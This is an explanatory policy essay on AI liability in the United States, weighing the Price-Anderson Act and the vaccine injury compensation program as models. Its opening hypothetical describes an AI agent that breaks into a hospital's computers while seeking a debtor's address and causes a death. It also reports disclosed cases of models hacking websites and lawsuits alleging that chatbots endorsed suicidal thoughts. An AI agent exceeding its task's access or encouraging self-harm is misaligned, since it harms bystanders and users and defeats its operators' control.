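# Price-Anderson, the vaccine injury act and Section 230 as precedents in arguments about AI liability

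## What a liability statute would change for people harmed by AI

In the United States, a person injured by someone else can normally sue under tort law, which is mostly made by state courts. Congress has replaced or limited those lawsuits for a few industries, including nuclear power in 1957, childhood vaccines in 1986 and online content in 1996. It has not done so for artificial intelligence, and people debating whether it should often cite the three older laws as models to copy or mistakes to avoid. They disagree mostly about whether a statute would make liability predictable, whether it would spread losses too large for one victim or firm to bear, and whether it would weaken the incentive to be careful.

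### Suing over AI harm today

Suppose a debt-collection firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to find people who owe money. The agent runs on a model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. While looking for an address, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down the emergency room for a night, and a patient dies. The break-in, at least, is plausible, because AI firms have disclosed several cases in which their models hacked government websites and outside companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

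The patient's family can sue on two main grounds. One is negligence, which requires the family to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the death. The other is product liability. In its strict form, the family must prove that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the death, but not that the defendant was careless.

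Courts have not settled whether product liability law applies to AI. They have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. The best-known test so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. In a brief reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the defence argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas, that the complaint identified no legal duty, and that the First Amendment barred the claim. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the design-defect claim.

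Lawyers read that ruling differently. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says the court decided that the app could count as a product because the complaint concerned its design, not what it expressed. Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026), in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, think the court left the product question open. The parties settled before a court had to clarify the point.

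More cases are pending, including twelve suits against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Rulings so far have mostly been preliminary. In April a federal judge let a murder-suicide case against OpenAI continue, but the dispute was over whether a parallel suit in state court should end the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

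Negligence claims have got further than product liability claims in a neighbouring industry, social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The same court declined to extend product liability to the platforms, a decision that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* criticizes. So a jury may find that a company designed its software carelessly even if the judge does not treat the software as a product.

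Negligence law, however, could leave the hospital family without compensation. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. New technologies have few well-established precautions, and a developer that does what its rivals do may have been careful enough. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that no amount of reasonable care can eliminate the risk from agents, in which case a negligence rule would leave some victims with nothing even when it works as intended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody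 liable.

Even who owes a duty of care is unsettled. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who pays for harm by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be, and noted that developers and users both shape what a model does. The debt collector will therefore blame the model, while the developer blames the instructions the debt collector gave it.

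Causation gets harder to prove with each person or firm between the model and the injury. The family must show that the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that it was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A federal suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University tests this where the person in between is a criminal. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Many scholars think that opaque and unpredictable models strain the ordinary idea of causation so badly that existing law is inadequate, a view that *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) calls technological exceptionalism.

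If the family does win against both firms, it still has to collect the money. Juries commonly assign each defendant a percentage of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full award from either firm, and the firms then divide the cost between themselves. States differ on when that rule applies. Where it doesn't apply and the debt collector can't pay, the family loses the debt collector's share.

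### Five choices

Congress or a state legislature could change any of this. Anyone drafting a liability statute has to make five choices, and most of the terms used in the AI debate are names for the options.

1. Who is liable? Tort law lets the family sue everyone who contributed. Channeling means directing all liability, or all payment, for an accident to one party, whoever else contributed. The frontier developer alone would then pay for the patient's death, even if the debt collector had given the agent reckless instructions.
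2. On what standard? Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless, so a developer that had run every known safety test would still pay. At the other end is immunity, a rule that bars a claim altogether, so that the defendant pays nothing. Pearson (2026) proposes something close to it for end users of AI, a "negligence shield" that would protect, say, an office worker whose agent went astray.
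3. Up to what amount? A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a defendant or an industry must pay for one event. Under a $10 billion cap, a developer whose model blacked out half a continent would owe $10 billion and no more. A liability shield is the general name for a statute that protects a defendant from suits, whether by a cap or by immunity.
4. Who funds the payment? It can be the defendant, its insurer, the rest of the industry, its customers or the taxpayer. No-fault compensation is payment from a fund to injured people who need not prove that anyone was to blame. A levy on AI subscriptions, for example, could pay the family a fixed sum while the two firms went on arguing about the agent.
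5. What does the victim give up? It may be the right to sue, or a jury, or damages above a set figure. Since most tort law is state law, Congress takes such rights away by preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A draft bill from June 2026 would displace state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Whether a clause of that kind also ends tort suits depends on its wording.

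Even without a statutory cap, a firm's assets and insurance limit what victims can collect. A firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes. If an uninsured developer worth $50 billion is liable for a $500 billion loss caused by its model, a court can award the full sum, but the victims can collect at most $50 billion, leaving $450 billion uncompensated. Losses on this scale do happen. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The same developer could cover 40 percent of the first and about 0.3 percent of the second.

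The shortfall also affects how much care the firm takes beforehand. Suppose the $500 billion accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but only $50 million of that falls on the firm's owners, who cannot lose more than the firm is worth. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would cost society much less than the expected loss, but it would cost the owners more than it saved them. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Friedman points out that it already exists in ordinary tort law, where it is called judgment-proofness.

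A statutory cap therefore matters only if it is lower than what the firm could pay anyway. A cap of $100 billion would change nothing for this developer. A cap of $10 billion would reduce its financial incentive to prevent the accident from $50 million to $10 million a year. Harsher liability does not help with the largest losses either, unless someone provides more money to pay claims. Weil, who favours using tort law to govern AI, concedes in a commentary for LawAI that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms.

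### Two drafts that would enlarge liability

A liability statute can make defendants pay more as well as shield them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means 100 or more deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or accumulate over twelve months from one developer's models.

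The bill loosely channels liability to frontier developers. All those that contributed to the model are jointly and severally liable. Deployers, resellers, cloud providers, universities and end users are exempt, but only from claims under this bill, so a victim could still sue the debt collector for negligence. A developer that releases a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

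*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues for dropping the negligence standard mainly because victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the information about design and safety decisions. This is a good argument for not requiring victims to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation. After an attack with a biological weapon, for example, someone would have to trace the weapon back to a model's answers.

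The bill's remaining choices favor victims on paper. It does not cap damages, and victims keep all their existing claims. It also voids arbitration clauses for claims under the bill, as well as contracts that make other firms cover a frontier developer's liability. But it creates no fund and requires no insurance. If the $50 billion developer caused a $500 billion loss, victims would still recover only a tenth of it, unless a second solvent developer had contributed to the model. The bill would therefore most help victims of disasters large enough to meet its threshold but small enough for the developer to pay for.

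One emergency room closed for one night would probably fall below that threshold. For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute has a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). It would settle the product question by treating the developer as the manufacturer of its model. According to the institute's summary, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect what each contributed.

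Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on October 7, 2026, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The draft covers harm that developers' agents cause. As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be responsible even if they took reasonable care, which makes it a strict liability rule. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. The dead patient, who never dealt with an AI company, is such a third party.

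Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' hacking capabilities. The family would have to argue in court about which restrictions were reasonable, which they would not have to do under the CLAIM Act.

### Courts or Congress

The case for leaving all this to the courts is that judges make rules in real disputes, in response to harms that have happened rather than ones legislators imagined. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised the common law to senators in September 2026 as "flexible and adaptable", though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The case for a statute is that developers, insurers and potential victims would know the rule before an accident. Arnold (2023) warned senators that courts may be slow to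 respond because they see only the cases in front of them.

Congress passed a liability statute for each of the three industries now used as precedents for AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay for one accident and sets up the insurance to cover it. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires people with vaccine injuries to seek compensation from a no-fault fund before they can sue a manufacturer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives websites immunity from most claims over what their users post.

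## 1957: nuclear accident insurance under the Price-Anderson Act and its use as a model for AI

In 1954 Congress ended the federal government's monopoly on nuclear materials and let private companies build reactors. Uncertainty over liability held them back, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors. A severe accident was unlikely but could bankrupt a utility, and in 1957 insurers would cover no more than $60 million. Suppliers ran the same risk, because victims could also sue the maker of a faulty part. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which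 licenses reactors.

The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy $60 million of private insurance and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more for each accident. It capped total liability at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, and victims could not sue anyone for damage above that amount.

Congress then gradually replaced the public money with private money. From 1965 the government's share fell by a dollar for every dollar that private insurance rose above $60 million. In 1975 Congress added a retrospective premium, an insurance payment that every member of a pool owes only if one of them has an accident. The pool grew as utilities built more reactors, and when the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, private money alone exceeded $560 million. That effectively ended the indemnity for large reactors, and the cap has since followed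 the size of the pool. By Brown's account, the 1988 amendments raised the cap about tenfold, from roughly $715 million to $7.3 billion.

The 1988 amendments also created a federal claim for nuclear accidents, the "public liability action". Federal courts can hear all the suits over one accident, but they apply the law of the state where it happened, including its tort law, except where that law conflicts with the Act.

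### Who pays for an accident now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance, which costs about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The pool has 95 reactors, so these payments could raise up to about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may fall short, operators owe up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor. The liability cap is the total of these amounts, a little over $16 billion.

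Operators pay the retrospective premium only after an accident. The law limits the payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years to collect.

If damages exceed the cap, victims depend on Congress for further compensation. The Act sets out a procedure for considering it but does not specify a source of funds. The commission's authority to bring new reactors into the system expires on December 31, 2065. Reactors already in the system by then keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

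### What victims have to prove

Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims of a nuclear accident can sue a supplier as well as the operator. The operator's insurance covers anyone found liable for the accident, so the money comes from the same place whoever loses in court. The act channels payment through the operator's insurance without changing who is legally liable, and it does not create a general rule of strict liability.

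Victims sometimes still have to prove fault. Defendants lose most of their defenses only if the commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release of radiation. Victims then still have to prove their injury or property damage, the amount of the loss, and that the radioactive material caused it. Congress added this waiver of defenses in 1966 because many states did not have strict liability for nuclear accidents. After a less severe accident, defendants can still argue that they were not at fault.

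The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, did not qualify. Insurers still quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, but the lawsuits went on until 2003. Arceneaux and colleagues report that insurers paid about $71 million in all, of which $29 million went on expenses rather than compensation. The total was well within the plant's own insurance. No accident has ever cost enough to trigger the retrospective premium, which is the part of the Act that writers on AI most often want to copy.

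### A $100 billion accident and a pool of six AI firms

If an accident at one reactor did $100 billion of damage to the public, the Price-Anderson system would cover about 16 percent of it at today's amounts.

| Source of money | Most it would pay | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance on the plant | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Retrospective premiums (95 × $158 million) | $15.0 billion | 15.0% |
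| 5 percent surcharge | $0.75 billion | 0.75% |
| Congress, if it chooses | $83.7 billion | 83.7% |

An accident that large is possible, though unlikely. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, plant operators' estimates of off-site economic costs in the most extreme accident range from about $6 billion to $57 billion. They put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors at once, at more than $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for such an event would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release would count separately.

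Nuclear operators can afford the premium of $158 million per reactor because so many reactors contribute. If six frontier AI developers formed a pool and each promised the same amount, together they would owe $948 million, less than 1 percent of a $100 billion loss.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, mentions a much larger sum, $200 billion, and suggests that a cap far above it would make developers do less business rather than take more care. Raising $200 billion would require $33.3 billion from each of the six firms, about 211 times the premium on a reactor. Paid over ten years, that is $3.3 billion a year from each firm. By comparison, Arceneaux and colleagues found that some nuclear operators might be unable to pay if the annual premium went above $50 million per reactor.

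### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

Trout wants to adapt the nuclear system to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the infrastructure affected. The developer would be strictly liable, although it could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Liability would be exclusive to the developer and capped, and insurance would be compulsory.

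On the first two points he goes further than Price-Anderson, which keeps suppliers legally liable and waives defenses only after severe accidents. He argues that exclusive liability reduces litigation and keeps several policies from paying out on one event, so insurers can offer more cover to the industry. He also thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

One objection to a liability cap is that it creates moral hazard. Trout replies that a firm's assets already limit what it pays, so a cap well above the firm's worth, with insurance to match, would make more money available for compensation than unlimited liability does.

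In the earlier example, a $50 billion developer might cause a $500 billion accident. With a $200 billion cap and full insurance, victims could collect $200 billion instead of $50 billion. At the same one-in-a-thousand yearly risk, an insurer that charged only its expected payout would set the premium at $200 million a year. The $100 million safeguard, which the uninsured owners had no financial reason to buy, would now save twice its price in premiums.

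This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is effective and then lowers the premium. Otherwise the firm pays the same $200 million premium with or without the safeguard, and its owners have less reason to buy the safeguard than they would without insurance, because the insurer now bears the loss. Trout's answer on moral hazard is therefore good on compensation, but whether it is good on safety depends on how well insurers can measure the risk of an AI system.

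Price-Anderson does not meet his condition for individual operators. An operator whose reactor melts down owes the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other operator, even if it could afford far more. Its largest potential loss is its own plant. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times what insurers paid over claims from the public. An AI developer, by contrast, would still have its model if the model helped someone black out a city.

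Trout gives other reasons for making insurance compulsory. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium replaces an uncertain future cost with a definite one now. Compulsory insurance also prevents safer developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with only the worst risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has also called for nuclear-style insurance for AI.

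### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman would pool the losses without requiring anyone to buy insurance. Under his proposal, shared residual liability, a developer that causes a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and the other frontier developers would cover the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the policyholders of a bankrupt member. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from rough measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

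Suppose six developers, each worth $50 billion, share equally any loss that one of them can't cover. If one causes a $200 billion loss, it pays $50 billion and the other five owe $30 billion each. If the loss is $500 billion, the other five would owe $90 billion each, which is more than they have. All six would go bankrupt and victims would still be $200 billion short.

The scheme deals with moral hazard better than Price-Anderson does, because the firm at fault loses everything before its rivals pay anything. Friedman is not sure this is always wise. Bankruptcy might destroy a firm that was close to an important safety advance, or send its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. One alternative is for the rivals to pay earlier, as a loan to the firm at fault.

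Friedman expects developers to respond by watching one another. They might agree on audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in models, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. But if victims rarely win against the first developer, its rivals will have little to fear, so the scheme needs a workable liability rule, which Friedman leaves to others.

### What the cap is worth to operators

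A liability cap is a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against damage above it. Its size is much harder to establish. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, had no record of large accidents to work from, so they inferred the risk from the premium that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They assumed that damages follow a log-logistic distribution, which has a long tail of rare, very costly events, and fitted it to both numbers. They then calculated the subsidy from the expected damage above the cap, and estimated it at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $21 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

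Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on the article, showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. Insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell had counted only accidents whose total damage stayed below $160 million, so those accidents had to account for the entire premium. If *q* is the damage from an accident in millions of dollars, the corrected curve has to satisfy two conditions:

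- The expected value of min(*q*, 160), per reactor per year, is 0.28. Insurers therefore expect to pay $280,000.
- The probability that *q* is 10,000 or more is 0.0000008. A $10 billion accident thus has a yearly chance of 8 in 10 million at each reactor.

*Capping Environmental Liability*, by Heyes and Liston-Heyes, reports that refitting the model lowered the estimated Price-Anderson subsidy to $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after them.

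In the magazine Regulation (2002), Anthony Heyes later called both results "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that the insurer based its premium on the true odds of a disaster, and Heyes doubted that anyone there knew those odds. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If economists can't reliably price the nuclear cap after decades of reactor operation, they are unlikely to have a reliable figure for a cap on AI liability before it becomes law.

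It is also unclear whether the cap made operators less careful. Heyes thought that in theory it must weaken their incentive to prevent the worst accidents, but he found little or no hard evidence on the size of the effect. A regulator can also order operators to take precautions, whatever their incentives are.

### Did insurers make reactors safer?

Trout argues that insurers have helped make nuclear plants safer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that writes the liability policies, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with operators. Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout cites research that found the institute very effective. In one case, a utility did not act on the institute's warnings, so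 the institute passed them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

This is decent evidence that an industry can police itself, but weaker evidence for copying Price-Anderson. Operators founded the institute after Three Mile Island, more than twenty years after the Act. The insurer that requires membership covers damage to the operators' own plants, under a commission rule separate from the Act. The commission was also tightening its rules over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from insurers.

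In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks more generally when insurance reduces harm. Insurance always brings some moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if insurers prevent more than they encourage. He argues that they have the most room to do so where firms would otherwise take too little care, for example because they can't pay for a disaster, are racing competitors or are overconfident. He finds all of these problems among frontier AI developers. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because those people can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

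Trout recommends an insurance mandate for AI that applies only to catastrophic risks. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would cover the few largest firms. Developers could not satisfy the mandate by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires the coverage. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the study.

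### Where AI differs from nuclear power

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) challenge Trout most directly in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI. They think a better comparison is insurance against cyberattacks, which has done little to make companies secure. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had poor data. Attackers also changed their methods, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums after a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers judged a customer's security by questionnaire, partly because more intrusive checks would have driven customers to competitors. Since they couldn't tell which companies were careful, they based most premiums on revenue or industry, and careful companies saved little. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and to do more to help developers avoid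 lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents.

Trout's single insurer would remove one of these problems, because a developer required to buy cover could not escape an inspection by switching companies. The insurer could also pay for safety research without worrying that competitors would benefit.

An insurer would still need to know what to inspect for. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Trout points out that nuclear insurers also have too few accidents to rely on, so they model how one failure could lead to another. But engineers understand fairly well how a reactor loses its cooling, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. I expect this to be the harder problem for an insurer, and neither mandatory insurance nor an insurance monopoly solves it. Mandatory incident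 reports, which Schwarcz and Wolff prefer to new liability rules, would at least supply some data. They would also fit Trout's plan, since he does not offer insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

Causation is also hard to prove. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and writes an attack, the hospital and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Under exclusive liability, as under the strict liability bills, victims would still have to trace the attack to a particular model. A statute could require developers to keep records that help trace attacks, but these would be of little use for models that anyone can download and run privately.

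Six developers can't spread a loss as thinly as the owners of 95 reactors, and a disaster at one could sink the share prices of the rest just when their payments came due. Trout and Friedman both see advantages in a small pool, because one insurer can get to know a handful of firms, and the firms can watch each other. That may make accidents less likely, but it wouldn't help each firm raise $33 billion if one happened.

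Trout envisions the government as reinsurer or indemnifier for losses larger than developers and insurers could pay, much as it was when Price-Anderson began. In 1957 taxpayers backed $500 million of the $560 million in coverage. The nuclear industry took over their share 25 years later, once it had 80 large reactors.

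## 1986: no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries and its use as a model for AI

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act because companies were leaving an established industry, whereas it wrote the Price-Anderson Act for one that barely existed. Parents had begun to blame DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), for disabilities and developmental delays in their children. They filed nine product liability suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Production problems at Lederle in 1984 led to a national shortage.

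A lasting shortage would have killed children. Whooping cough killed more than 4,000 Americans a year before routine vaccination, most of them infants, and about a dozen a year afterwards. Makers of other vaccines told Congress that they could hardly get liability insurance and were thinking of leaving the market too. Injured families were also unhappy with how slow and expensive it was to win compensation in court. Congress therefore gave manufacturers a liability shield and, in return, gave families no-fault compensation from a new fund.

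### One family's claim

Hannah Bruesewitz had a DTP shot in April 1992, at six months old. She started having seizures within a day and had more than 100 over the next month. Her doctors diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents could not go straight to court, because the Act bars suits for more than $1,000 against a vaccine's maker until the family has tried the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). They filed a petition there in April 1995.

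A petition for compensation names the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, as the opposing party. Government medical staff review the child's records, and Justice Department lawyers argue the government's side. A special master, an officer of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims who works much like a judge, decides the case without a jury.

The Vaccine Injury Table determines what the family has to prove. Each entry lists a vaccine, an injury and the period within which symptoms must start. The current table includes, for example, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after flu vaccines. If the child's case matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves that something else did. A family whose case matches no entry can still win, but it has to present a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury and show a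 logical sequence of cause and effect and suitable timing.

A successful claimant can recover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the estate receives $250,000. The total award has no cap, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which runs the program. Punitive damages are unavailable. The program also pays claimants' reasonable legal fees, even if they lose, as long as they brought the claim in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Their lawyers may not charge them anything more.

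The compensation money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. Manufacturers include the tax in the price, which means that vaccine buyers in effect insure the few people who are injured.

Hannah's parents alleged injuries listed in the program's injury table, but a special master rejected their claim in December 2002, more than seven years after they filed it. The program paid their lawyers $126,800. They then rejected the result and sued the manufacturer, as the Act allows every claimant to do. According to Justice Department records cited in the case, 99.8 percent of successful claimants accepted their awards, and so gave up the right to sue.

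### Which suits survive

The family sued in Pennsylvania in 2005, arguing that Lederle should have designed a safer vaccine. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to two. It held that the Act preempts every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects, whether based on strict liability or negligence.

A claimant who has been through the program can still sue over a manufacturing defect, such as a contaminated batch. The claimant can also sue over inadequate warnings, but a manufacturer that followed federal rules is generally protected unless there is clear and convincing evidence of negligence, fraud or other unlawful conduct. The manufacturer is required to warn only the doctor, not the patient.

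People still use these openings to sue. In 2022 hundreds of people sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). Most had first filed with the program, which lets claimants withdraw if it has not decided their case within 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions so that his clients could sue. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that people who had missed the program's filing deadline could not sue.

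The justices in *Bruesewitz* also disagreed about what would make manufacturers improve their vaccines once families could no longer sue over design. Justice Antonin Scalia, for the majority, wrote that design suits prompt better designs and compensate the injured, and that the Act does both by other means. It directs the health secretary to promote vaccines with fewer adverse reactions, sets up a federal research program and makes manufacturers and doctors report side effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also withdraw the license of an unsafe vaccine. Scalia added that taxing vaccines while still allowing design suits "would hardly coax manufacturers back into the market".

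Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the result was "only carrots and no sticks", because no federal law obliges a manufacturer to improve a vaccine as science advances. The FDA judges the vaccines that companies submit and does not consider whether a better one was feasible. Competition adds little pressure to improve, because most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers.

Sotomayor has the stronger argument on the practical question, because a power to withdraw unsafe vaccines does not require anyone to develop safer ones. Scalia thought her doubts about federal agencies "probably questionable" but irrelevant, because the Court had to decide what Congress meant, not whether Congress had chosen well.

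### What the program has paid, and how fast

By August 2026 people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, almost exactly half. It had spent about $5.7 billion, including $650 million on lawyers. The average award was roughly $378,000.

Claimants have done much better lately. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that have been decided, 74 percent led to an award. The all-time figure is lower partly because the court dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal 2011 and 2012, while clearing a backlog of some 5,000 claims that vaccines cause autism. The claimants have also changed. Three-quarters of the awards since 2006 involve flu shots, and adults filed about 94 percent of the petitions in a recent 17-month period, as Pearlman (2025) told the program's advisers in *Report from the Department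 of Justice*.

An award doesn't prove that a vaccine caused the injury, because about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that it did. Even if every award is counted as a vaccine injury, such injuries are rare. In its summary, HRSA puts the rate at about one person compensated per million doses, although its own table lists 11,050 awards for 5.65 billion doses, or nearly two per million.

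Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. HRSA now reports an average of two to three years. A 2014 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found an average of five and a half years for petitions filed since 1999, or three and a half without the autism cases. The law still allows only eight special masters, although new petitions rose from 803 to 1,301 a year in the decade to fiscal 2025. More than 3,400 cases were waiting in September 2025.

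Legal fees suggest that the process isn't simple either. Lawyers received about 5 percent of the program's spending in fiscal 1995 and 31 percent in fiscal 2025, although part of the rise comes from smaller awards.

*No-fault vaccine insurance* (1999) examined how the program decided its hardest cases, the 786 contested claims that ended in published opinions during its first eight years. Claimants did better when their injuries closely matched the table, but outcomes also depended on the choice of lawyer and expert witnesses and on which special master heard the case. Most of the claims concerned pertussis vaccine, and the study found that the program had kept those families from suing manufacturers by paying for injuries that scientists did not recognize as effects of the vaccine. Over the same period, vaccines became easier to obtain and more children received them. A program can evidently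 stabilize an industry even if it gets causation wrong, provided that it errs towards paying and the awards stay affordable.

In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom used the program to test the popular idea that specialized courts for medical malpractice would pay more people, and pay them sooner. She found reason to doubt it. Reiss (2015) replied in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* that the program's failings did not justify scrapping it. The two positions are compatible. Taking three years to resolve a claim is a poor result for a system meant to take eight months, but a family suing in an ordinary court would also have to prove fault.

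COVID-19 vaccine injuries fall under a separate federal program from the VICP, one that gives manufacturers much broader immunity from lawsuits. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Both programs are no-fault, so that feature alone is a poor guide to how many people a fund will pay.

### Whether manufacturers became less careful

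Critics argue that the 1986 Act made vaccines more dangerous. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, says the Act removed manufacturers' economic motivation to ensure safety. This moral hazard argument is plausible in theory, because a company saves nothing by preventing an injury if its customers pay for every injury through a tax. But the foundation asserts the effect without measuring it.

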